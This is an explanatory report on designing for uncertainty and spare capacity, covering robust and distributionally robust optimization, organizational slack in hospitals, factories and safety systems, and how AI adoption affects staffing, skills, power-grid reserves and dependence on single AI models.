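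The robust antenna design is less conservative because it doesn't protect against very unlikely combinations of errors. Protecting against the worst combination, in which all 40 errors do as much harm as possible, would have raised the stray signal to 0.110. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski instead require a constraint to hold with a margin of Ω standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a violation is at most e^(−Ω²/2), or about one in a million when Ω is 5.24. They warn that this method requires strong reasons to believe the errors are random and have a known, light-tailed distribution. If the total error had the same standard deviation but a heavy tail with an exponent of 3, the chance of a violation could be about 1 in 700.

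### Structures with fragile hinges

A method from 2026 applies worst-case design to flaws in a structure. In topology optimization, a program divides a space into small elements and decides which of them should contain material. The resulting designs often depend on a few thin connections, much as an optimized forest depends on unbroken firebreaks. Wang, Aage and Sigmund (2026), in *Sensitivity Hot Spot Penalization*, add a penalty to the objective:

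performance loss + *κ* · (largest sensitivity)

Sensitivity here measures how much the structure's performance changes when the amount of material at one point changes slightly. Wang and colleagues prove that the penalty approximates the worst damage an opponent could do by adding or removing a total amount of material *κ*, where *κ* is a share of the whole design space. The opponent would concentrate the changes where the sensitivity is highest, so only the largest sensitivity matters.

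For an L-shaped beam, the penalty reduced the peak sensitivity from 4.24 to 0.90 and made the beam only about 3 percent more flexible. For a mechanism that turns a push into a pull, it widened a narrow hinge from about three elements to seven. Wang and colleagues then altered the most sensitive material in both the penalized and the ordinary designs, up to twice the amount the penalty had allowed for. The penalized designs consistently lost less performance. In a three-dimensional version of the mechanism, the penalty cut the peak sensitivity by about half but reduced output by 9 percent.

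The penalty is based on small changes, so it may underestimate the harm from larger flaws. An older method calculates how each design would perform if manufacturing left too much or too little material everywhere. In an earlier comparison by Sigmund, the older method produced somewhat more robust mechanisms than the penalty did, especially when much of the surface wore away, but it requires more computation.

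### DRO over a set of distributions

A designer who knows the possible disturbances but not their exact frequencies can use DRO. For the probability-loss-resource model, the problem is

minimize over resources: max over *Q* in *U* of Σ *q*ᵢ · *l*ᵢ

*Q* is a list of the hazards' probabilities *q*ᵢ, and *U* is the *ambiguity set*, the collection of distributions the design protects against. Designers commonly choose among a few kinds of ambiguity set.

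In a *contamination set*, most of the probability follows the disturbance model, but a share *ε* may fall anywhere. An *f-divergence set* limits how far the ratios between the true probabilities *q*ᵢ and the assumed probabilities *p*ᵢ may depart from 1. KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²/*p*ᵢ, are two ways to measure this. A *Wasserstein set* limits the amount of probability that moves multiplied by the distance it moves. If the limit for a forest is 0.1 kilometers, for example, all the sparks may land 100 meters from where the forester expects them, or a tenth of them may land 1 kilometer away. A Wasserstein set therefore requires a meaningful distance between disturbances, and there is none between a flood, a strike and a software fault.

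The choice of uncertainty set affects how seriously the designer takes rare hazards. Under the nominal design for the three hazards, the expected loss is 0.82. If a tenth of the probability may fall anywhere, the worst case puts it all on the rarest hazard, whose probability rises from 1 to 10.9 percent, and the expected loss becomes 1.99. With a chi-squared set whose limit is also 0.1, that hazard's probability rises to only 3.5 percent and the expected loss to 1.28, so the same number represents a very different belief in each set.

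### Redesigning the three-hazard example

Suppose the designer chooses the contamination set with a share of 10 percent. For any allocation of resources, the worst expected loss is then

0.9 · *J* + 0.1 · (largest loss)

where *J* is the expected loss under the original disturbance model. To reduce this sum, she moves resources from the most common hazard to the rarest one. Once the two rarer hazards cause equal losses, she has to protect them equally, because improving only one would leave the largest loss where it was.

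At the optimum, the worst distribution gives the most common hazard a probability of 81 percent and the other two 9.5 percent each. The best allocation is the one an ordinary designer would choose if they believed these pessimistic probabilities. It divides the budget in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities (0.900, 0.308 and 0.308), so the hazards receive shares of 0.593, 0.203 and 0.203. The losses are 0.68, 3.92 and 3.92.

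The new design raises the expected loss under the original model from 0.82 to 1.01, but keeps it at or below 1.30 for any distribution in the set. This guarantee does not apply if the most common and the rarest hazard swap probabilities, because the swap moves 89 percent of the probability, far more than the set allows. Even then, the new design's expected loss is 3.89, compared with 11.56 for the nominal design, because its largest loss is only 3.92.

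| Share of probability that may fall anywhere | Resources | Largest loss | Expected loss as planned | Expected loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703, 0.222, 0.074 | 12.49 | 0.82 | 11.56 |
| 2% | 0.667, 0.211, 0.123 | 7.16 | 0.86 | 6.79 |
| 10% | 0.593, 0.203, 0.203 | 3.92 | 1.01 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 0.480, 0.260, 0.260 | 2.85 | 1.26 | 2.83 |
| 63% or more | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

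As with a limit on the largest loss, the first steps away from the nominal design give the most protection for each increase in planned loss. Allowing for a share of 2 percent raises the planned loss by about 5 percent and reduces the loss after a swap by about 40 percent. For shares of 63 percent or more, the best design is the equal split, which is the fully worst-case design.

A contamination set also shortens the heavy tail. It gives the same allocation as minimizing the average loss with the largest loss capped at 3.92. With many hazards, all those below a certain probability would receive equal protection and cause equal losses, so the power law would stop at that loss.

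### DRO for trained models

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed *group DRO*, an early and influential use of DRO in machine learning, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It divides the training examples into known groups, such as waterbirds photographed over land, and minimizes the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves almost no training loss to reduce in any group. Group DRO therefore helped only when Sagawa and colleagues also kept the network from fitting its training data so closely. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points in their tests.

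Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, use DRO to fine-tune language models without labeled groups. Their program cuts each answer into at most eight pieces, mostly at points where the model was unsure how to continue. It then gives more weight to the pieces with high loss. In the version with a chi-squared set, the quantity to minimize is

average loss + √*ρ* · (standard deviation of the losses)

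where *ρ* is the limit that defines the set. This is at least as large as the worst average over the set, and equal to it when *ρ* is small enough. The version with a KL set multiplies each piece's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss.

One study fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 mathematics examples using distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and compared the results with those of the same training method without DRO.

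| Test | Without DRO | Chi-squared set | KL set |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| School arithmetic in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

For programming, they fine-tuned another model of the same size, Qwen3-8B. The KL version raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, from 37.8 to 40.5 percent, but lowered it by 2.4 points on an easier test. A recent method without DRO scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench, at 40.9 percent. Training with DRO took about 16 percent longer.

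In these tests, DRO improved accuracy without a large loss elsewhere, but this is weak evidence that it protects against distribution shift. The largest gain was on school arithmetic, which Jin and colleagues consider closest to the training data, and the gains after translation into Spanish were much smaller. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 is 22 more problems solved out of 500, and another run might give a noticeably different number.

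### The ambiguity set is also a model

A designer who uses a robust method still has to decide what might go wrong and by how much. Data can help her choose the size of an ambiguity set. With *n* independent observations, she can choose an f-divergence set that probably contains the true distribution, and its limit on divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. This accounts for errors due to a short record but not for later changes. After a thousand quiet years of observations, the set would be very small even if the climate or the technology were about to change.

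Enlarging the uncertainty set for safety reduces performance, as the equal split shows. A larger set also doesn't help if it grows in the wrong direction, as with the controller that tolerated a large excess of gain but almost no shortfall.

The kinds of set differ in how they treat a hazard with an assumed probability of zero. Suppose the designer adds a fourth hazard that has never occurred but that she can protect against in the same way as the others. With an f-divergence set based on KL or chi-squared divergence, she allocates no resources to it, because these measures do not allow a probability of zero to become positive. With a contamination share of 10 percent, she allocates 14 percent of the budget to it. The expected loss under the original model then rises from 1.01 to 1.24, and it would rise further with each additional hazard she imagined.

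If nobody thinks of the fourth hazard, none of these methods assigns it any resources. Only resources not committed to a particular hazard, such as spare staff or stock, could then reduce the loss.

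## When does spare capacity protect an organization?

Management researchers use the term *slack* for the staff, time, stock, money or capacity an organization has beyond what normal operation needs. Richard Cyert and James March made slack a central idea in their 1963 book on the behavior of firms, in which it lets a firm keep operating when its environment changes. L. J. Bourgeois added in 1981 that slack lets an organization change its strategy on its own initiative. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Organizational Slack or Goldilocks and the Three Budgets* adopts his definition and describes one way slack arises. Managers often stop looking for improvements once results are satisfactory, and slack is the difference between those results and the best possible ones.

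A hospital's slack may include empty beds, a stock of medicines, cash, free time between operations, a second generator, and nurses who can work on more than one ward. The second generator takes over within seconds but can only replace the first one. Cash can buy almost anything, but using it to add a trained nurse may take months.

### Why slack looks like waste

Suppose a workshop has one mechanic, whose repairs take an hour on average. If *u* is the share of the time that she is busy, the average wait before a repair begins, measured in average repair times, is

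wait = *u* / (1 − *u*)

The formula assumes that customers arrive at random, independently of one another, and that the mechanic serves them in order. It also assumes that repair times vary at random, with many short repairs and a few long ones, and that demand stays the same long enough for the queue to stabilize.

| Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait after a 5% rise in demand |
|---|---|---|
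| 80% | 4 hours | 5.25 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours | 399 hours |

At 80 percent utilization, the mechanic is idle for 8 hours of a 40-hour week. An owner who fills most of that time with work gets 19 percent more repairs for the same wage. Customers wait longer, and the workshop will cope less well with extra demand, but the accounts do not show how much less.

A short surge is less dangerous than the 399-hour average suggests, because demand would have to stay higher for decades before the wait came near that figure. After 1,000 working hours, or about six months, the average wait would be roughly 40 hours, which is still twice the original. The wait at the less busy workshop would have settled at 5.25 hours within weeks.

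Slack is needed here only because arrivals and repair times vary. If every repair took exactly an hour, the average wait would be half as long, and if customers also came at regular intervals, nobody would wait even with the mechanic busy 95 percent of the time. Combining the queues of two such workshops, so that either mechanic can do any repair, also cuts the average wait at 95 percent from 19 hours to about 9, although both mechanics are as busy as before.

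### Hospitals that are almost full

Hospital deaths also seem to rise steeply near full capacity. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) studied 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, such as stroke and pneumonia, in 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. They calculated how full each department was every night. Occupancy had no detectable effect on deaths in the first week after admission until a department was 92.5 percent full, but above that level deaths rose quickly. About 17 percent of the patients experienced such crowding, and Kuntz and colleagues attribute one in seven of these patients' deaths to it, or 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample.

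Their explanation is that a hospital has several kinds of slack, which run out at about the same time. Planners usually aim for an average occupancy of 85 to 90 percent. As a department fills up, managers ask for overtime, hire temporary nurses and cancel planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. When this isn't enough, staff begin to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and make more mistakes because of stress.

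Kuntz and colleagues had to account for crowded hospitals sending their healthier patients home early. The patients who remain are sicker, so a larger share of them die even if their care is just as good. The statistical model corrects for this, but wards do not fill up at random, and the cause of the crowding, such as a bad flu season, may also make patients harder to treat. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore good but not conclusive.

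Kuntz and colleagues calculated from the fitted model that extra staff who come in only when a department is nearly full would prevent as many deaths as permanent extra staff, at 43 percent lower cost. They also calculated that pooling beds among nearby hospitals would have prevented 34 percent of the deaths due to crowding. Pooling works because the danger rises so abruptly. Moving a patient from a ward that is 95 percent full to one that is 80 percent full makes the first safer without making the second more dangerous. If deaths rose in a straight line with occupancy, the move would not reduce total deaths.

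Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports on a University of Basel study in which smaller Swiss hospitals reached their capacity limit much earlier than large ones. Queueing theory predicts this, because random variation in the number of patients is larger relative to the size of a small hospital.

### The record of lean production

Factories face the same choice about stock. In just-in-time production, which Toyota developed, a firm replaces large stores of parts with small, frequent deliveries. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories long live inventories* recounts how Western firms adopted the method in the 1980s and 1990s and came to regard inventory as a possible sign of waste. Advocates of just-in-time also argue that stock hides faults. If a machine makes bad parts and the next worker has a week's supply of good ones, it may be a week before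 anyone notices.

In a sample of about 2,500 publicly traded manufacturers from 1971 to 2019, Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, identified about 185 that had adopted just-in-time production. After adoption, firms held 13 percent less inventory relative to their sales, and their sales were 9 percent higher. Adopters' sales growth varied 17 percent less than that of other firms. But when severe weather struck the area around a supplier's headquarters, adopters' sales fell 8.6 percent more than those of the supplier's other customers. A less strict comparison, with more firms, gave a difference of only 2.5 percent, which could be due to chance.

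Better firms may be more likely to adopt just-in-time production, so Ortiz does not conclude that it caused the higher sales. If we still take both estimates at face value, an adopter whose supplier suffers bad weather sells about as much as it would have without just-in-time production, and it sells more in other years. A firm that knows the risk could therefore still be right to adopt it.

When many firms keep little stock, a crisis can do more harm to the whole economy, because customers of a firm that runs out cannot turn to a competitor that has also run out. Ortiz built a model of an economy with many lean producers and compared it with one resembling the 1970s and 1980s. Profits in the lean economy were 8.8 percent higher in normal times. But a supply disruption large enough to match the fall in US output at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic reduced output by more than twice as much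 as in the older economy. The model leaves out the pandemic's effects on workers and government support, so it shows what supply disruptions alone could do.

Spare stock has to last as long as the disruption. *The Aggregate Effects of Global and Local Supply Chain Disruptions* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that delivery times for inputs rose from 60 to 100 days during the pandemic, and that firms lacked the stock to absorb the delay. A firm that ordered parts 60 days ahead and kept two extra weeks of stock would have had no parts for 26 days.

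The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes lean production, replies that critics pay too much attention to low inventory. It blames the long global transport network between factories and their customers. Small deliveries from a supplier in the next town are much less risky than small deliveries from another continent. But when a firm buys from far away and still keeps little stock, both choices add to its risk.

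### Do firms with more slack perform better?

On average, firms with more slack are more profitable. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance*, a 2004 meta-analysis of 80 samples from 66 studies, found this link for all three types of slack that researchers usually distinguish. *Available* slack is money at hand, *recoverable* slack is excess overhead that managers could free with some effort, and *potential* slack is the ability to borrow more.

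Profits also create slack, because successful firms accumulate cash. Studies that compared slack with performance in a later period did not find a stronger link, as they should have if slack took time to improve performance. Carnes, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, note that later studies continued to produce conflicting results. Their meta-analysis suggests that part of the benefit depends on whether a firm uses its slack to compete more aggressively and in more varied ways.

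The kind of slack matters as well. In a study of 162,633 private firms in 26 European countries, Vanacker, Zahra and Collewaert found that spare money was associated with better performance, though with diminishing returns, while spare staff was associated with worse performance, particularly in countries with strong labor protection. Managers can redirect money more easily than they can reassign people.

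The German hospitals would not necessarily do better with fewer nurses, because profit in an ordinary year is a poor measure of slack that exists for emergencies. Fire insurance also looks like a bad purchase in every year without a fire. Studies of bad conditions are more relevant. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* followed 951 new manufacturing firms over nine years and found that spare money acted as a buffer in hostile and changing markets. German firms that entered the 2008 crisis with heavy debts, and so had little potential slack, tended to perform worse. Heavy debt can also be a symptom of earlier trouble, so this is a correlation too.

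Too much slack may harm even activities that need some. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies and found that innovation rose with slack up to a point, then fell. They proposed that slack lets people experiment but also makes them less disciplined about ending poor projects. Because the study covered only two companies, it is weak evidence for the best level of slack in other organizations.

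Agency theory, which studies conflicts of interest between owners and the managers who act for them, explains the same decline less charitably. A manager with plenty of cash can keep a failing division alive for years, or buy companies in fields she does not understand, without a bank's approval. Owners who worry about this prefer to take the cash out and let the firm borrow, which also removes the firm's protection in a crisis.

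Slack can mislead even honest managers. *The silence of the slacked*, a 2025 article, argues that the spare resources that protect a firm from outside trouble can also weaken the signals that should make managers look for solutions. For example, managers of a firm with large reserves may be slow to notice that customers are leaving.

### Backups that make things worse

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that one form of slack, redundancy (duplicate parts and added safety devices), makes a system more complex and so creates new kinds of accidents. He is most pessimistic about systems that are both *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can respond.

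Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) recount one of his examples in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Redundancy can also encourage risk-taking. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets had a second rubber seal behind the first, and the managers who approved the shuttle's last launch, in cold weather, relied partly on that backup. The first seal failed and caused the second to fail.

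In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan applied the argument to people, warning that adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001 could make the sites less secure. One of the new guards might help the attackers, guards might leave the work to one another, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses.

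Bunn (2004) pointed out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the strength of the effect depends on how much each added guard lowers every guard's chance of stopping an attack, which nobody has measured. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard has a 75 percent chance, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumes that each addition lowers the chance by 15 or 5 percent of its current value. If the force fails only when all its guards fail, its chances of stopping an attack are as follows.

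| Number of guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15 percent each | Minus 5 percent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Bunn also suggests that guards might become more effective in larger groups, because a large force can require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a disaster, and because guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He recommended testing this with mock attacks. He also cites evidence that some American plants increased the number on duty by making the same guards work longer, which tires the guards and adds no spare ones.

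### Independent and shared causes

Redundancy protects well against failures that affect one part at a time. Suppose a plant's pump fails 1 percent of the times it is needed. If pumps fail independently, two fail together once in 10,000 times and three once in a million. Now suppose that once in 1,000 times, an event such as a flood or a maintenance error disables every pump. Two pumps then fail together about once in 909 times and three about once in 999, so the third pump adds little protection. Dulac and colleagues describe an L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left out the same seals on each. The two computers on Ariane 5 also shared an error.

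Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations*, which do dangerous work with few disasters, are more hopeful about redundancy. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* and were surprised by how flexibly the crews worked, having expected a rigid hierarchy. At least three people share control of the gear that stops landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

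According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original project found that these organizations relied on a particular mindset and culture as well as on redundancy and technology. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarizes the later advice of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, which includes watching for weak signals of trouble and deferring to whoever has the most expertise. These habits partly address the worry that slack hides warnings, because people who investigate small problems can notice trouble before the slack runs out.

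Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow, because they consider aircraft carriers and air traffic control fairly simple, well understood and loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. But delay and distance are forms of slack, so the critique supports slack of this kind. Perrow's objection is much stronger against added devices that interact with the rest of a system than against spare time, which loosens the coupling he considers dangerous.

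### When slack pays

Suppose the designer in the three-hazard example holds back 10 percent of her budget for a mobile crew that goes to whichever hazard occurs. The crew arrives late, so it is only half as effective as the same resources already in place. Her expected loss still falls from 0.82 to 0.73, and her largest loss from 12.49 to 11.84, because the crew helps against all three hazards. The crew also limits the loss from an unlisted fourth hazard to 19, which the formula would otherwise leave unlimited. In general, a small reserve lowers the expected loss if it is more than a third as effective as resources in place when there are three hazards, or more than a tenth as effective when there are ten.

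This advantage requires that hazards rarely occur together, since the crew cannot be in two places at once. Reserves that depend on a market have the same limitation. A hospital with plenty of cash can replace its masks after a warehouse fire, but in the spring of 2020 every hospital was trying to buy masks, so a stock of them was more useful than cash. A pooling agreement between neighboring hospitals likewise helps when one of them is crowded but fails when an epidemic fills them all.

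Spare capacity is worth most where demand varies a lot and existing capacity is nearly all in use. If a workshop is busy 95 percent of the time, adding a tenth to its capacity cuts the average wait from 19 repair times to about 6. If it is busy 50 percent of the time, the same addition hardly matters. The cost and benefit are easy to compare when the hazard is known. A spare transformer that costs $100,000 a year pays for itself on average if it prevents a $5 million loss more often than once in 50 years. The owner will buy it only if she bears enough of that loss, so lean firms may hold less stock than their customers would want.

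Slack has to stay unused most of the time, and this may be the hardest condition to meet. A hospital that opens new beds and fills them with patients having planned operations will soon be above 92.5 percent occupancy again, unless it can cancel those operations when emergencies arrive.

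## Is AI removing spare capacity from organizations and infrastructure?

AI is using up spare capacity in some places and adding it in others. The clearest loss is in the power grid of the eastern United States, which has missed its target for reserves, partly because of new data centers. The evidence on staff and skills is weaker, since much of it comes from single studies or from companies explaining their own decisions.

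### Layoffs and spare staff

According to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count could be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes and workers who leave and aren't replaced. It could also be too high, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

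The monthly figures give some reason to suspect that employers' stated reasons for job cuts don't reliably measure AI's effect. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements can dominate a month, but AI's ability to replace workers did not fall thirtyfold in five months. Employers have attributed more of this year's cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI.

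Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that companies are spending the money from cut jobs on AI, whether or not AI replaces the workers. Companies around the world are investing more than $1 trillion in AI this year. A company that lays off staff to pay for computers loses those workers as a reserve, even if the computers cannot do their work.

Goldman also estimated AI's effect using a model that does not rely on companies' explanations. It estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. Payrolls outside manufacturing have grown more slowly in industries that use more AI, though this correlation does not show that AI is the cause. Only a quarter of American workplaces use AI.

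The effect may be larger for people starting their careers. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate depends on how well the researchers could separate AI from other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. If the estimate is right, firms will lose reserve capacity later, when they need experienced staff but have trained too few people.

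Layoffs are also a poor measure of lost slack, because AI changes how much work is left for people. Suppose a call center gets 80 calls an hour and has ten agents who can each take 10, so it can handle 20 more calls than it normally gets. If a chatbot handles half the calls and the company keeps all ten agents, they can handle 60 more. If the company lets four agents go, the remaining six can handle 20 more, the same margin as before the chatbot, and managers may conclude that they have lost no slack. But if the chatbot breaks down, those six agents can take only 60 of the 80 calls that come in each hour.

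In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment of how many staff it needed had been inadequate. The Swedish payments company Klarna, which had said its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, also began recruiting customer service staff again that year. Reversals like these get more news coverage than successful automation, so the two cases do not show how often firms cut too deeply.

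Firms may also keep workers for some time after AI has made them less necessary. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do the same with AI, automation would first add slack, because the same staff would have less to do. Firms would then remove that slack in a recession, when layoffs have many causes and it is hardest to tell which ones automation made possible.

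### Do people lose the skills they would need without AI?

A doctor who can work without an AI tool is a backup for it, so a hospital can lose some of its reserve if doctors' unaided skills decline, even if no staff leave. The best-known evidence is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four centers had introduced a program that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

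The study compared only 795 patients before with 648 after, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. It also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the fall. Critics pointed to workload, since the number of examinations in the study, with and without the program, rose from 795 to 1,382.

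The examinations in which doctors did use the program strengthen this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also a lower rate than before the program was introduced, although randomized trials have generally found that such programs raise detection. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time per patient. A loss of skill could also have lowered both rates, so the study is a good reason to investigate further but does not settle the question.

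Other workers have learned from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI system. Agents with the system solved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. During outages, agents who had used the system for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it. A new agent learns from reading good replies all day, while an experienced doctor already knows what an adenoma looks like and may only become less watchful. AI might therefore build skills in beginners and weaken them in experts, but two studies of such different jobs are not enough to establish this.

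Any loss of skill would be easy to miss in an organization's average results. Suppose a program raises doctors' adenoma detection rate by 5 percentage points when it works, but lowers their rate without it by 6 points. If the program is out of order 1 day in 100, the clinic's overall detection rate still rises by 4.9 points. To see the loss, the clinic would have to look separately at the days without the program, or schedule such days regularly, which would also give the doctors practice.

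### Thinner margins on the power grid

Engineers have measured spare capacity on power grids for decades, usually by the reserve margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds expected peak demand. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. According to PJM (2026), its July auction for 2028/2029 left it 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs to limit shortages to one in ten years. Its reserve margin for that year is 14.7 percent, below the 20 percent target reported by Utility Dive. The previous auction fell about 6,500 megawatts short, which was the first shortfall across the whole region.

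PJM's margin for the coming winter is adequate under normal conditions. PJM (2026) expects 182,426 megawatts of capacity, peak demand of about 147,500 and exports of about 3,200. This leaves roughly 31,700 megawatts to cover breakdowns. During Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, about 46,000 megawatts of generation failed. The same failures at this winter's expected peak would leave a shortfall of more than 14,000 megawatts, which PJM would have to close by importing power or reducing demand.

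PJM is already drawing on its reserves more often. It pays some customers in advance to cut their electricity use on request, and it called on them 15 times in 2025 and 2026, compared with eight times in the previous eight years. It also has emergency authority to make data centers switch to their own generators as a last resort, but has never used it.

Data centers are a major cause of the shrinking margin, though not all of them run AI. PJM also blames the retirement of old plants and the slow construction of new ones, and the July auction attracted only 525 megawatts of new capacity. The remaining plants have become less dependable. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports that unavailable energy rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours at coal plants and 19.1 terawatt-hours at gas plants. PJM lost its margin because demand grew faster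 than supply, not because someone used AI to tune the grid more finely.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, expects the problem to spread. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) finds that 13 of 23 regions may struggle to secure enough power over the next ten years. It forecasts that peak summer demand will rise by 224 gigawatts in that time, 69 percent more than the rise it forecast a year earlier, and attributes most of the increase in demand to data centers for AI and other digital services.

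Such forecasts have been too high before. Utility Dive reports that the Texas grid operator expected a summer peak of 90,500 to 98,000 megawatts in 2026, down from 112,000 in an earlier forecast that included utilities' estimates for large customers. NERC itself warns that some projects have slowed or failed to appear, and that lower forecasts would shrink the shortages it projects. *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) argues that the risk may be less severe than NERC suggests, and would count more of the power plants that are likely to be connected and more of the electricity that regions can import from one another.

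In the summer of 2026, the power grid's margins grew in much of North America. NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) reports that the grid had gained more than 58 gigawatts of resources in a year, while peak demand rose by about 11 gigawatts. The first figure overstates the gain because it includes 30.5 gigawatts of new solar panels that add only 16.4 gigawatts at peak demand. Even so, every region had enough power for a normal summer peak. The outlook for this winter has also improved, although Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (2026) reports that NERC expects demand to rise in 21 of the 23 regions.

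Data centers can provide some reserve by reducing their use when power is scarce. NERC gives this as one reason forecast demand in Texas fell 4.5 percent. But when they disconnect without warning, they create a new disturbance. In one incident in the eastern grid, data centers and similar customers abruptly moved about 1,500 megawatts of load to their backup generators, which left the grid with too much power and pushed up its frequency and voltage. The data centers' equipment protected them at the expense of the grid, much as protective devices at power plants did in the Iberian blackout.

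### Running closer to the limit

Operators can also use better information to reduce margins deliberately. A power line overheats and sags if it carries too much current. Operators traditionally set one fixed limit that assumes a hot day, which leaves capacity unused on cooler days. In West Texas, they now adjust the limits for air temperature and sunshine, a method called dynamic line rating. NERC presents this as a way to relieve overloaded lines and does not describe it as AI, but AI forecasts could extend the same idea to other kinds of reserve.

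Suppose a grid operator's errors in forecasting wind power have a standard deviation of 1,000 megawatts and she keeps three times that amount in reserve. If an AI forecast cuts the standard deviation to 700 megawatts, she can reduce the reserve from 3,000 to 2,100 megawatts and be just as safe from forecasting errors. But the 900 megawatts she cut would also have helped if a power plant had failed. Whether the better forecast makes the grid less safe overall depends on whether she keeps a separate reserve for such failures.

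AI may also help rebuild spare physical capacity. PJM is working with Tapestry, a Google project, to shorten the studies that a new power plant must pass before it can connect to the grid. Slow studies are one cause of PJM's shortage, but faster ones add capacity only once someone builds the plants.

### When two models disappeared overnight

An organization that depends on one AI model has little slack if the model becomes unavailable, as two of Anthropic's models did in June 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, on June 9. On June 12, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had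 no practical way to block only foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on July 1 (Bove, 2026). Some access to Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

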